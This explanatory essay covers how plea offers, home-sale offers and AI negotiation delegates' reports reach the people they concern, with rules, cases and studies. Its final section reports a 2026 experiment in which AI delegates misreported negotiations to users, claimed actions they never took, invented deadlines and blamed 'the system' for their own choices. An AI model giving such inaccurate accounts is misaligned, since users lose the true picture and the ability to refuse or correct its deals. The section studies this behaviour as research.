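The majority opinion (on FindLaw) named three ways to prevent disputes about plea offers. It presented them mainly as protection against late or invented claims, but they can also alert the defendant to an offer.

The first safeguard is to document a formal offer's terms and what happened to it. The second is to require every offer to be in writing, as New Jersey does. Neither would have been enough for Frye, whose lawyer had a date-stamped written offer. Under New Jersey's rule, the written offer goes to the defendant's lawyer, so the client still depends on the lawyer to pass it on.

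The third is to put the offer on the court record before a later plea or a trial. In New Jersey, the prosecutor and defence lawyer must discuss the case, including any plea offer, before an early court date, and then report on their discussions in open court with the defendant present. In 1992 the California Supreme Court encouraged a similar practice, with a record showing that the prosecutor had made an offer, that the defendant had been told its precise terms, and how he had responded.

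Arizona courts often hold a *Donald* hearing, named after a 2000 state appeals court decision. The judge typically goes over the offer and the sentence the defendant risks at trial, then asks him in person whether he understands them and wants to reject the offer. In Frye's case, a judge could have read out both options in the letter and asked him whether his lawyer had shown it to him. If he said no, the judge could have paused the hearing so that Frye and his lawyer could discuss it.

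This procedure lets defendants hear an offer without relying on their lawyers to pass it on, as civil clients still must. A prosecutor ordinarily can't write to the defendant directly, but can state the offer in court with the defendant present. The defendant's answer goes into a transcript that neither lawyer controls. The prosecutor also has a reason to take part, unlike the other side in most civil cases, because an offer that never reached the defendant could put a conviction at risk years later. An honest defence lawyer benefits too, since a client who refused the offer in front of a judge can't plausibly claim later that nobody mentioned it.

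The hearing has to take place while the offer is open. Frye had no court appearances between 9 November and 4 January, and the prosecutor's offers opened and expired in that time. A judge who asked about the offers on 4 January would have uncovered the lawyer's mistake a week after they expired, although Frye could still have asked the prosecutor to renew them before pleading guilty. Prosecutors could avoid this problem by setting the deadline after the next hearing.

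A judge who asks only whether the defendant received an offer will also miss bad advice. Cooper knew about his offer, so he would have truthfully answered yes. A judge who explains the possible sentence will catch some of these errors, but only if the court has the right figure. In *Parenti v. State*, a Florida case that Werner describes, the defence lawyer and the prosecution both initially told the defendant that he faced at most 15 years. He rejected a seven-year offer and received a 30-year sentence.

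## American real estate agents and the duty to present every offer

American real estate agents must tell a seller about every offer for her property, and a buyer's broker can ask them to confirm in writing that they have. Judges in Arizona read plea offers aloud to criminal defendants, but no judge does this for house sellers. Instead, the buyer's side has a reason to check, because a rejected buyer often wants to know whether the seller saw the offer.

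### The Realtors' code

The National Association of Realtors (NAR) sets out the duty in its *2024 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*. NAR is a private trade body whose members call themselves Realtors. Its code binds only those members, who must follow the law if it conflicts with the code. The standards on presenting offers have the same wording in the 2026 edition, which GAAR, a local Realtors' association, reproduces in *What's New in NAR's 2026 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*.

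Standard of Practice 1-6 requires Realtors to submit offers and counter-offers "objectively and as quickly as possible", but sets no deadline in hours or days. The word "objectively" applies to how the agent presents an offer as well as whether he mentions it. Suppose an agent gives the seller two offers, praises the buyer who came through his own firm, and says of the other only that banks can be slow. He has submitted both offers, but presented them in a way that gave the second little chance. An agent may still give honest advice, so such a breach is hard to prove.

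Standard 1-7 requires the seller's agent, known as the listing broker, to keep submitting offers until closing, when ownership changes hands. Closing can come weeks after the seller accepts an offer. A later offer may be useful if the first buyer cannot get a mortgage, but a seller who simply accepts it could end up bound to two buyers. The broker must therefore recommend that she get legal advice before accepting, unless the new deal depends on the old one ending. He doesn't have to keep marketing the house after she accepts the first offer. Standard 1-8 requires a buyer's broker to submit offers and counter-offers only until one is accepted.

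The seller can release the listing broker from this duty, but only in writing, whereas the Model Rule lets a lawyer's client do so by phone. If a seller orally tells her broker to ignore offers below $380,000, the broker must still tell her about one of $370,000 unless she signs a waiver. A written waiver also protects an honest broker, who can use it later to show why he did not pass on an offer.

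### How the written affirmation works

Since 2019, a buyer's broker who submits an offer has been able to ask the listing broker to confirm in writing that the seller received it, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Offer Presentation* (2018). The association's 2018 model rules for multiple listing services, the shared databases of homes for sale, had a weaker check. The listing broker had to arrange to present an offer as soon as possible or give the buyer's broker "a satisfactory reason" for not doing so, as the association explained in training slides.

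Suppose a buyer's broker emails an offer, hears that the seller has chosen someone else, and writes to ask whether the seller saw the offer. The listing broker must reply in writing, as soon as practical, either that he submitted it to the seller or that the seller waived the obligation to have it presented.

If the listing broker does not reply, the buyer's broker can prove a breach of the code from his own email, without knowing what the seller was told. If the listing broker cites a waiver, there should be a signed document to support it. If he affirms that he submitted the offer, he has made a specific claim that the seller can contradict, and he cannot easily say later that the offer never arrived or that he was waiting for a good moment to present it.

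The affirmation also leaves a checkable statement in the files of someone the listing broker does not control. It probably works best against forgetfulness and delay, because a broker who receives the request while the seller is still deciding can present the offer before replying.

Its main weakness is that the listing broker writes it himself. The seller does not have to sign it and may never see it. A broker willing to hide a $400,000 offer may also be willing to lie about it in writing, and the lie will come out only if somebody asks the seller. The buyer could write to her, but he may already be pursuing another house.

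The affirmation also leaves out how the seller's broker described the offer. If he told the seller that somebody who seemed unreliable had offered "about $390,000", he might still affirm that he had submitted the offer. The code also requires an affirmation only if the buyer's broker asks for one. A copy of the offer with the seller's dated signature would solve most of these problems, because a broker who had not shown the seller the offer would have to forge the signature.

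Standard 1-15 can help a buyer's broker decide when to ask for an affirmation that his offer was presented. If the seller agrees, the listing broker must tell buyers and their brokers, when they ask, whether there are other offers. If asked, he must also say whether he, a colleague at his firm or an outside broker obtained those offers. A buyer's broker who learns that he is competing with the listing broker's own client has more reason to want the affirmation.

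Local Realtors' associations hear complaints under the code. In model cases from the National Association of Realtors, a grievance committee first considers whether the allegations, if true, would violate the code. A hearing panel then looks for "clear, strong, and convincing" evidence. By that standard, a broker's failure to answer a request could be easier to prove than what the broker told a seller in private.

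### Offers held back over commission

A broker might also delay an offer while he argues about his own pay. Suppose a buyer signs an offer on Friday, but his broker keeps it until Sunday while he presses the seller's side to pay him 3% instead of 2.5%. If the seller accepts another offer on Saturday, the buyer loses the house and the seller never gets to compare the two offers.

Since 5 June 2025, Standard 3-2 has prohibited Realtors from "delaying or withholding delivery" of an offer while they try to negotiate compensation. They can still negotiate compensation, including in the offer itself. The rule applies to both sides, so a listing broker may not withhold an offer until the buyer's broker agrees to take less.

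According to GCAR's *Revisions to the Code of Ethics and Standards of Practice* (2025), NAR moved the ban from Standard 16-16, which many people had misread as forbidding pay negotiations at a certain stage of a deal. The old standard mainly addressed buyers' brokers who used an offer to change the listing broker's terms. The new wording is easier to apply because a panel can compare the date on the offer with the date of delivery.

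### State law in Oregon and Pennsylvania

States license real estate agents, and some legally require them to present offers, whether or not they belong to the National Association of Realtors (NAR). An Oregon statute requires a seller's agent to present all written offers "in a timely manner", even if the property is already under contract. The statute also covers other written communications, so the agent should pass on an email asking whether the seller would take $400,000.

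A separate regulation, *Offers to Purchase* in the Oregon Administrative Rules, requires the agent to record the date and time he delivered each written offer, and the response. If the seller rejects the offer, the agent must give the buyer a true copy. According to the Oregon Real Estate Agency, the state regulator, agents must also be able to show that each record reached their firm's managing broker within three banking days. This makes it harder to invent a record months later, after a complaint. But the managing broker is an imperfect check, because his firm may earn more from the offer the agent preferred.

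Records of deals that go ahead should also include who presented the offer, to whom, and any representations the agent made at the time, according to the Oregon Real Estate Agency's *Principal Brokers’ Guide to Records of Professional Real Estate Activity* (2022). A note of what the agent said is the closest these rules come to evidence of whether he presented an offer objectively, although he writes the note himself. Rules in Britain and Ontario also call for written records of offers, which a regulator can check.

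Buyers use the Oregon rules. *Communication Is Key* (Strode, 2022), written when Strode was the state's Real Estate Commissioner, describes complaints from buyers who suspected that their offers had not reached the seller in time. Some had followed the sale online until closing, especially if they thought that one agent or firm had collected both commissions. One complained that "the listing agent didn't present my offer" and had not even returned a rejection signed by the seller. Strode does not give the outcome, but he explains that neither the statute nor the regulation requires a seller to sign anything, so a missing signature does not prove a breach. The agent still has to produce the record of when he presented the offer.

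These complaints show how a public record can expose a problem that the affirmation misses. A buyer who offered $400,000 and later sees that the house sold for $390,000 has good reason to ask questions. The price doesn't prove the agent hid anything, since the seller may have preferred a buyer who could pay cash. If the house sold for more than $400,000, the buyer will probably assume he was outbid, even if his offer never reached the seller.

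Pennsylvania's rule is similar but has a broader exception. Its Real Estate Commission requires agents to present all offers and counter-offers in writing within "a reasonably practicable period of time", unless the property is already under contract. A backup offer that an Oregon agent must present may therefore fall outside Pennsylvania's rule.

The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *But My Seller Said… Offers Edition* warns agents against filtering offers by the seller's stated preferences. Some agents refuse to present an offer that does not meet the seller's criteria, or demand more documents before they pass it on. A seller who asked for cash offers only might change her mind about a buyer with a mortgage who would pay $30,000 more, but she can't consider that offer if her agent treats her preference as a limit and screens it out.

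### Why a broker might hide the better offer

Suppose a seller has agreed to pay a 5% commission, split equally between the listing side and the buyer's side. An outside broker brings an offer of $400,000. The listing broker has his own buyer, who offers $390,000. If that buyer gets the house, the listing broker keeps the whole commission.

| | Outside offer | Listing broker's own buyer |
|---|---|---|
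| Price | $400,000 | $390,000 |
| Total commission (5%) | $20,000 | $19,500 |
| Listing broker receives | $10,000 | $19,500 |
| Seller keeps | $380,000 | $370,500 |

By hiding the better offer, the listing broker earns another $9,500 and costs the seller $9,500. The amounts match because the outside broker's $10,000 share happens to equal the difference in price, so the seller and the listing broker have $390,000 to divide between them in either deal.

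The broker's share of the price gives him almost no reason to prefer the higher offer. With these commissions, his own buyer pays him more at any price above half of the outside offer:

5% × own buyer's price > 2.5% × $400,000, so own buyer's price > $200,000

No sensible seller would accept $201,000 for this house, so the broker's best chance to hide a better offer comes when the offers are close together. The seller is also least likely to suspect a better offer in those cases. Whether $9,500 is worth the risk to the broker depends on how likely he is to be caught and how large the penalty would be.

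Agents at traditional firms give the firm a fixed share of their commissions, usually 40% to 60%, according to Han and Hong's *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (2015). An agent who keeps half would gain $4,750 from hiding the offer. His firm would gain the same amount, and many firms pay bonuses to agents who sell the firm's own listings. The firm that supervises the agent may therefore have the same motive to hide the offer.

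Standard 1-5 lets a Realtor represent both the buyer and the seller only after full disclosure and with the informed consent of both. If the seller knows that her broker also represents the buyer offering $390,000, she can ask whether anyone else has made an offer, but she still depends on him for the answer.

### What agents do when they sell their own homes

Brokers have another conflict of interest even when every buyer comes from outside the brokerage. Suppose the seller could get $410,000 instead of $400,000 by waiting two more weeks. She would keep $9,500 of the increase, and the listing side would receive $250 for the extra advertising and showings. The broker would usually do better to persuade her to accept the first offer and move on to the next house.

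*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) tested whether this incentive affects sales. An agent who sells his own home bears the full loss from accepting too little, so the study compared these sales with sales that agents handled for clients. After controlling for the homes' observable features, it found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than clients' homes.

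On a $400,000 house, 3.7% is $14,800. A listing side with a 2.5% share would earn only $370 of that. Both differences are consistent with agents waiting for a better price on their own homes and encouraging clients to settle for less.

The study does not show that agents hide offers. It compares final prices and time on the market, so it cannot distinguish an offer the client never heard about from one she accepted on bad advice. Any harm from hiding offers would add to the gap between agents' own sales and their clients', since an agent cannot hide an offer from himself. But bad advice would also add to it, and agents may prepare their own homes better or be more patient because they know the market.

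The incentive to sell quickly may even encourage agents to present the first acceptable offer promptly. An agent who wants a quick sale is more likely to exaggerate the offer's merits, or suggest that no better one will come, than to hide it. That would break the duty to present offers objectively, but a written affirmation would not reveal it. Agents are most tempted to hide an offer when they have another buyer who pays them more.

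### Later studies of the price gap

Agents may simply own better houses. Levitt and Syverson used 61 words and phrases from the listings to help account for differences in quality. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, examined sales in Phoenix and Atlanta using more than 1,000 words and phrases. A statistical procedure selected those that helped to predict either the price of a house or whether an agent owned it. Predicting ownership matters because leaving out a phrase that has little effect on prices overall can still distort the comparison if the phrase appears more often in listings for agents' own houses.

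Agents' own homes sold for 3% to 4% more in both cities when the analysis left out the text, much as in the earlier study. Including the text reduced the premium to 1.7% in Phoenix, and the premium in Atlanta was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had mistaken differences between houses for agents exploiting their clients.

Their result weakens the case that agents shortchange clients, but it may understate how much they do. The listing agent writes the description. If he takes more care over the description of his own home, and that care attracts buyers, part of the premium reflects better service to himself. Controlling for the text would remove that part along with differences in the homes' quality.

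*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* reports that sellers with a real estate licence received about 1.6%, or $3,200, more than other sellers, a premium close to the Phoenix figure. Spouses, siblings and parents of licensed agents received about the same premium, so agents do not seem to need to own the house themselves for it to sell for more. The premium was larger for people with training in appraisal and smaller where public property records were informative, which suggests that sellers lose less when they can check an agent's claims about value elsewhere. Records of past sales can show a seller that $390,000 is a low price, but they do not include a $400,000 offer that her agent never presented.

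### Steering buyers before they make an offer

The duty to present offers applies only once someone makes an offer, so a broker who wants to sell to his own client can try to prevent others from bidding. He might show the house to his firm's buyers first, or tell outside brokers that the owner is away. Standard 3-8 forbids Realtors from misrepresenting whether a property is available to view, but the seller is unlikely to know about buyers who never saw the house.

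The best evidence on such behaviour concerns buyers. About 20% of home sales in North America are in-house, meaning one firm represents both the buyer and the seller. Han and Hong studied one large metropolitan area from 2001 to 2009, using data on a third of the homes sold through its multiple listing service. They compared agents who share each commission with their firm to agents who keep the whole commission and pay fixed fees. Firms that share commissions earn more from each extra side of a deal, so they have more reason to reward in-house sales.

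Agents at those firms were more likely to sell their buyers an in-house listing, especially when the outside commission was low. The difference shrank considerably after a new law required agents to tell clients in writing that the firm was acting for both sides. Han and Hong estimated that buyers' own preferences explained 64.3% of in-house sales and that agents' promotion probably explained the rest. They also estimated that the law made buyers in that market $690 million better off.

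These figures depend on a model of what buyers would have chosen and the assumption that nothing else related to commissions changed when the law did. Still, the drop after disclosure is hard to explain if agents had only been matching buyers with suitable homes. Han and Hong also describe an earlier Hawaii study in which houses sold faster and for less when one firm represented both sides. Both effects weakened after a 1984 law required full disclosure of the arrangement. Telling clients about a conflict seems to restrain agents somewhat, even when nobody can see which houses or offers they have left out.

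### After the 2024 commission settlement

In 2024, the National Association of Realtors (NAR) settled lawsuits in which home sellers claimed that its rules had kept commissions high. Listing brokers can no longer advertise in the multiple listing service what they will pay a buyer's broker, and buyers now agree in writing what their own broker will earn. The buyer may pay all of it or ask the seller's side to contribute.

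As a result, a seller learns less about an offer from its price alone. Suppose one buyer offers $400,000 and asks the seller to pay his broker 2.5%, while another offers $395,000 and asks for nothing. Before she pays her own broker, the seller would receive $390,000 from the first offer and $395,000 from the second. If her broker reports only the prices, the first offer will wrongly look better.

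The settlement does not remove the motive to hide an offer. Suppose each side now pays its own broker 2.5%. The listing broker still earns $10,000 from the outside offer of $400,000. From his own buyer's offer of $390,000, he earns $9,750 from each side, for the same $19,500 total as before. The seller loses $9,750 by taking the lower offer, slightly more than under the old arrangement.

NAR's 2026 code also drops Standard 3-4, which required listing brokers to tell buyers' brokers when a seller had negotiated a lower commission for sales where the listing broker found the buyer himself. NAR deleted the rule on the grounds that it assumed the old system of advertised commissions. The disclosure could help outsiders understand why an offer failed. If the commission is 4% on an in-house sale and 5% on others, an in-house offer of $396,000 leaves the seller $380,160, more than the $380,000 she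 would keep from an outside offer of $400,000. Without the disclosure, an outside buyer who sees the house sell for $4,000 less than he offered may suspect that the broker hid his offer, even though the seller made a sensible choice.

Nobody appears to have measured whether brokers have withheld offers more or less often since the settlement. Researchers could compare in-house sales before and after the change, as Han and Hong did with the earlier disclosure law. To find withheld offers, they would have to check unsuccessful buyers' accounts against sellers' accounts.

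## Written offer records in Britain and Ontario

British estate agents must send the seller details of each offer in writing, and brokerages in Ontario, Canada, must keep a record of the written offers they receive. Both must do so without being asked, whereas an American broker gives the affirmation only on request. The Ontario record can stay in the brokerage's files unless the regulator asks for it.

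### The British duty to forward offers

The Estate Agents Act 1979 lets the government declare certain practices undesirable, and an agent who engages in one risks a ban. *The Estate Agents (Undesirable Practices) (No. 2) Order 1991* lists these practices. *Assured Advice 12*, guidance from the agents' trade body Propertymark, explains that one of them is failing to forward accurate details of an offer to the client promptly and in writing. The Order sets no deadline in hours or days.

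The duty covers any offer the agent receives, including conditional and spoken ones. If a buyer phones to offer £310,000, the agent must report the offer to the seller in a letter or an email. The seller then has a written record of the price, which she can compare with the buyer's account if she ever speaks to him. If she does not want to hear about some kinds of offer, such as those below £290,000, she must tell the agent in writing.

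The Order also forbids agents to misrepresent an offer or a buyer, including the buyer's status, either knowingly or without caring whether the statement is true. Propertymark gives the example of an agent who pretends that an offer has not arrived. An agent who tells the seller, without checking, that a buyer has no mortgage agreed could also break the rule, even if he forwarded the price correctly.

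A separate rule bars agents who sell other services, such as mortgages, from discriminating against buyers who are unlikely to use those services. For example, Bristol City Council's *Keeping clients informed* says agents must not make such buyers have a mortgage survey before passing on their offers.

### Bans, warnings and redress

The regulator can ban someone for breaking one of these rules only if it is also satisfied that the person is unfit to do estate agency work, according to the explanatory note to an earlier version of the rules, *The Estate Agents (Undesirable Practices) Order 1991*. In a less serious case, it can issue a warning. The Director General of Fair Trading originally had these powers. The National Trading Standards Estate and Letting Agency Team, which local councils run, now has them.

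Recent bans or warnings over a concealed offer are hard to find. In an earlier case that Estates Gazette reports, the applicants asked the regulator to act over employees who had allegedly misrepresented the details of an offer. The regulator refused, and refused again on reconsideration. The applicants had to sue the regulator, and a court partly upheld their challenge, finding that, on the alleged facts, two employees had engaged in an undesirable practice. The decision suggests that misdescribing a single offer can be enough to trigger the regulator's powers.

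Sellers can also complain to a redress scheme, which can award compensation without a court case. Estate agents must belong to one. Property Redress, one of the schemes, received 4,220 enquiries in 2025, up from 2,863 the year before, and expelled 85 of about 19,000 firms, according to Property Industry Eye's *Agency complaint enquiries soar amid “challenging and evolving” property climate*. These figures cover complaints of every kind and don't show how many concerned offers. They also leave out clients who never learn of an offer, as do complaints against lawyers.

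### The BBC's undercover investigation

In early 2025 a BBC reporter, Lucy Vallance, worked for six weeks at the Abingdon branch of Connells, one of Britain's largest estate agencies. The BBC was investigating "conditional selling", in which an agent suggests that a buyer must use the firm's own mortgage or legal services or risk losing the deal. Connells has signed a code of practice that forbids this. The BBC broadcast its investigation on 14 July, according to Property Reporter's *Estate agents accused of conditional selling in BBC investigation* (2025).

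The BBC's *Dubious sales tactics at two leading estate agencies uncovered* describes the sale of a three-bedroom house owned by Julie Gallagher, who was asking for offers over £300,000. Fifteen people came to an open-house viewing on a Saturday, and others wanted separate viewings. That Monday, the senior branch manager at Connells, the estate agency, seemed interested in two possible buyers, who were both talking to the firm's mortgage brokers. The next day she told staff not to arrange any more viewings. One of the two agreed to take out a mortgage through Connells and so became what the branch called a "hot buyer". Gallagher rejected this buyer's first offer and later accepted a higher one.

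A cash buyer was also interested and, the reporter later heard, might have offered more. Connells said it spoke to the buyer on the Monday and that she was undecided. She called again later that day, but the branch missed the call and did not follow up. When the reporter raised the matter, the office administrator told her that "just a sale" was "not good enough" for Connells.

The mortgage was reportedly worth about £2,000 to the firm. The manager said the whole deal, including the seller's fee and the chance to sell the buyer's old house, could bring in £10,000. If the firm charged Gallagher 1.5% of the price, an extra £10,000 from the cash buyer would have earned it only £150. At that rate, the cash buyer would have had to outbid the other buyer by about £133,000 to match the £2,000 from the mortgage. As in the American commission example, the firm's share of the price gave it little reason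 to look for a higher bid.

Connells denied conditional selling and said the customer had suffered no harm. It said there were other offers on the house and Gallagher had accepted the highest. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint, because the cash buyer never made an offer. Connells also said that only two of the 14 properties the branch sold in those six weeks went to users of its mortgage service. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many unsuccessful buyers also used the service. Two sales out of 14 would be weak evidence of favouritism if one bidder in 20 used it, but weak evidence against favouritism if one in three did.

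The BBC did not show that Connells had hidden an offer. Property Reporter quotes a commentator who accused agents of "withholding offers from sellers", but the evidence about Gallagher's house does not show that. An older allegation against Connells is closer to withholding. Property Industry Eye says it reported almost two years earlier that the firm resubmitted a buyer's offer after the buyer apparently changed their mind about using its mortgage service.

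Gallagher could have received a letter about every offer on her house without learning that the cash buyer existed. The BBC concluded that the rules may not cover agents who sideline a potential buyer in this way. The rule against discrimination seems to fit this case better than the duty to forward offers, since the Bristol guidance also forbids agents to refuse or delay sending information to buyers who don't want their services. But an investigator would have to prove why nobody returned the cash buyer's call, and the agent could easily give an innocent explanation.

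### What Ontario brokerages must keep

Ontario's rules on offer records also protect buyers from agents who invent rival bids. Under the Government of Ontario's *Trust in Real Estate Services Act, 2002*, a buyer's agent may present only written offers, and no agent may claim to have a written offer that does not exist. Since July 2015 the seller's brokerage has had to keep evidence of the offers it receives. The regulator, a not-for-profit corporation called the Real Estate Council of Ontario (RECO), can use this evidence to check how many offers there were.

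If an offer does not lead to a purchase, section 20 of the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 579/05* (2005) requires the brokerage to keep a copy for at least a year after receiving it. If the buyer was the client of a registered agent, the brokerage can keep a summary instead. The summary must identify the property, the seller, the buyer and the agents, and carry the buyer's signature. It must also give the date and time of the offer, when and how the brokerage received it, and when it expired.

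The summary leaves out the price and all other terms. If a buyer offered C$780,000 and the agent told the seller C$750,000, the summary would not expose the lie. RECO would need the offer itself, perhaps from the buyer.

The summary must also give the date when the brokerage presented the offer to the seller, but only "if" it did so. A brokerage that hid an offer could therefore leave the date out and still have a complete record, though an investigator who noticed the missing date would have good evidence against the brokerage. A dishonest agent could enter a false date, since the seller does not have to sign the summary, but the seller could reveal that it was false if anyone asked her.

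The penalties for poor records can be severe. A brokerage convicted of breaking the Act or this regulation faces a fine of up to $250,000, and an individual faces up to a $50,000 fine, just under two years in jail, or both. These offences do not include breaches of the code of ethics, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 365/22* (2022). The code contains the general duty to promote and protect a client's best interests, so an agent who gives a seller bad advice about an offer may face only professional discipline, while a brokerage that loses the written offer can be prosecuted.

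### Asking the regulator for a count

A buyer who made a written offer, or the buyer's agent, can ask RECO how many offers the seller's brokerage received. Under the Act, RECO "may" then make an inquiry. If it does, the brokerage must answer and, on request, hand over its copies or summaries. RECO tells the buyer the number, but generally not the contents of the other offers or who made them.

The count works well against invented offers. Suppose an agent tells a buyer that she is competing with four other offers, and she raises her bid by $30,000. If RECO finds only two offers, including hers, she has strong evidence that the agent lied.

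Letting buyers ask for a count of offers works less well against offers hidden from the seller. Suppose the brokerage receives five offers, tells every buyer that there are five, and shows the seller four. A buyer who asks for a count will be told that there were five, which is correct and matches what the agent said, but doesn't reveal that the seller missed an offer.

RECO's procedure goes further than the Act. According to its *Inquiring about the number of offers on a property*, RECO asks the brokerage how many offers it received and conveyed to the seller, reviews the brokerage's documents and contacts the people involved. If RECO asks the seller how many offers she saw, her answer of four will reveal the missing offer. But a false presentation date could be enough to hide that offer if RECO relies on the brokerage's paperwork.

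The seller cannot ask RECO for a count, because it accepts these requests only from buyers who made an offer and from their agents. She can file an ordinary complaint, but she first needs a reason to suspect something. A disappointed buyer could give her one by telling her the count he received.

### Sharing offers openly

According to RECO's *Number and content of competing offers*, the seller's agent must tell everyone who has made a written offer how many competing offers there are. Buyers therefore should not normally have to ask RECO for the number. Oral offers and offers that a buyer is still preparing do not count.

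Since 1 December 2023, the seller has also been able to direct the agent in writing to share the contents of offers, and the agent must then give that information to everyone who has made an offer. She can choose to share the closing dates but not the prices, for example, and can change her mind at any time, even after seeing the offers. Without her written direction, the agent may not share the contents. Information that would identify a buyer always stays private.

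Sharing prices gives buyers a better chance of noticing that the seller never saw their offer. A buyer who bid $820,000 and learns that his rivals bid $790,000 and $805,000 knows that he offered the most. If he loses, he has a reason to ask whether the seller saw his bid, although she may have preferred an offer with fewer conditions. The information still comes from the seller's agent, who could leave out a bid. The seller may also have good reasons to refuse to share prices, since some buyers might not want others to see their terms. RECO suggests that such a buyer's agent could try to submit a confidential offer.

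### When anyone looks at the records

Some sellers set a date for considering offers, and a buyer may make a "pre-emptive" offer before that date. If the seller has asked to hear of such offers, the agent must tell her about it. When someone complains about how an agent handled a pre-emptive offer, RECO (2023) looks for the seller's written directions and requests copies of all the offers or the summaries.

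A brokerage may have lawfully destroyed its copy of an unsuccessful offer before the seller has reason to complain. For example, a seller might learn 14 months after an offer was made that the rejected buyer bid $20,000 more than the winner. Prosecutors can bring charges up to two years after the facts reach the responsible official, so they could still bring a case after the best evidence is gone. The retention period for records of completed deals is six years, according to RECO's *Ask the Registrar* (2018). A careful brokerage may keep unsuccessful offers that long too, because RECO (2025) lists them among the usual contents of a deal's file.

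RECO also inspects brokerages without waiting for a complaint. According to RECO's *Annual Report 2025*, it completed 1,308 inspections that year, 23% more than in 2024, in a province with 3,738 brokerages. Complaints prompted 58 of the inspections. In another 616, inspectors analysed financial and trade records, which could include offers, and in 417 they checked trust accounts, where brokerages hold customers' deposits. In 2023, 88% of inspected brokerages needed no further action, according to RECO's *Consumer protection awareness*. That figure covers all the rules an inspector might check, and an inspector who finds a complete set of summaries may not have asked any sellers which offers they saw.

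Records can fail to prevent trouble even when they are checked against an outside source. Brokerages must compare their trust accounts with the bank's records every month. But in 2025, concern about how one brokerage, iPro Realty, had handled deposits led the Ontario government to appoint an administrator to run RECO in place of its board. Offers are harder to check than deposits because there is no equivalent of a bank statement listing the offers a seller should have seen.

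## How accurately AI delegates report to their users

Researchers can check an AI delegate's reports more thoroughly than a regulator can check a real estate agent's, because the software keeps every message the delegate sends to either side. In one experiment, all eight AI models tested sometimes misreported a negotiation to their users. The worst did so in almost half of its runs, and the best in roughly one run in 80.

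### Bargaining games with a private channel to the user

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, negotiate in seven simple games. In some they haggled over the price of a car or a bicycle, and in others they divided $100 or a stock of camping supplies. The same model represented both sides. For each game and model, the researchers ran 100 negotiations without a user and 100 with a user on one side, for a total of 11,200.

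A delegate without a user started with a written description of what to aim for, while a delegate with a user had to ask the user about this through a channel the counterparty could not see. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. Much like the plaintiff in the corridor, this simulated user could not see the negotiation, but no deal became final without its consent.

The researchers counted a delegate as misreporting if it told its user something inconsistent with the negotiation or left out an important alternative. They separately counted "hallucinated actions", which are false claims to have done something, such as sending a counteroffer, and cases where the delegate pressured the user to hurry when nothing in the game justified it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a user in which each failure occurred at least once.

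| Model | Misreporting | Hallucinated action | Unsupported urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 13.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

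The average misreporting rate depends heavily on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model at the time of its release. The other seven models average 8.3%. Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, served as judges and simulated users but did not negotiate, so the study has no rates for them.

Sol read the logs and decided which reports were false. To test it, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand. Across all the failures it looked for, Sol had an F1 score of 0.84 per negotiation. F1 equals 1 when a judge makes no mistakes and falls when it misses real failures or flags ones that didn't happen. The next best candidate scored 0.58, so a different judge could have produced quite different counts. One person's labels for 20 negotiations are also limited evidence of how accurately Sol judged 5,600 runs with a user. Sol belongs to the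 same family as the two models with the lowest rates and may have undercounted their false reports, although DeepSeek's model and one of the Qwen models also had rates below 5%.

The choice of simulated user mattered less. In a smaller test with two games and three delegates, misreporting ranged from 11.7% to 15.5% depending on which model played the user. Real people could behave differently from these models, for example by asking harder questions or approving deals without reading them.

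### What the false reports looked like

Some of the false reports resemble what a lawyer might say to end a case early. In one sale, a delegate urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another delegate gave its user two minutes to object before it finalised a deal, although the game had no clock.

A delegate dividing $100 misreported both its own actions and the counterparty's. The other side wanted $43. The user told the delegate to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The delegate agreed, but then accepted $43 without offering $42 and told the user that the other side had "held firm at $43". The user approved the deal. The other side's user had authorised $41 as a fallback, so offering $42 would probably have worked. The mistake cost only a dollar, but the user had no way to discover it.

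Two delegates blamed "the system" for their own actions. One told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the counterparty's proposal instead, and then said the system had finalised it. The other was dividing some books, two hats and a ball. The counterparty offered the user both hats, but the delegate reported an offer of both hats and the ball, and the user approved. The delegate then called this report an error it needed to correct in its private notes, but accepted the offer anyway. When it had to ask the user for final consent to the real terms, it said that "the system is asking me to confirm a different allocation".

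By then the delegate's notes recorded its own false message as the true account of the deal, so it is hard to tell whether the delegate was covering up the mistake or had lost track of it. The user refused to consent and asked for the original allocation, which nobody had offered.

The game's software protected this user from approving a deal on false terms by attaching the recorded proposal to the request for consent. This did not help the user who paid $43, because the recorded price was correct but the delegate gave a false account of how the other side had bargained. A trade confirmation has a similar gap, since it shows the price of a trade but not whether the broker tried to get a better one.

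### Passive users, transcripts and consent

A demanding user might push a delegate into exaggerating, so Pan and colleagues also tested delegates with a passive user, who answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The failures became less common, but most of the problem remained, with delegates committing at least one of the three failures in 8.6% of runs, compared with 14.3% with an active user.

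The researchers tested three other changes on four of the models. Letting the user read the whole negotiation barely affected the rate of these failures (13.9%, compared with 13.4%), although a user with the transcript can catch a false report. Giving the delegate the user's private goals at the start, so that it did not have to ask for them, did not help either (15.8%).

The rate fell from 13.4% to 4.3% when the researchers removed the final request for the user's consent. They suggest this is because the consent step is a key point at which the delegate describes the deal. A delegate that reports less often has fewer chances to misreport, just as a lawyer who never called his client would have a perfect record on this measure. But the delegate's user also learns less and loses the power to refuse the deal.

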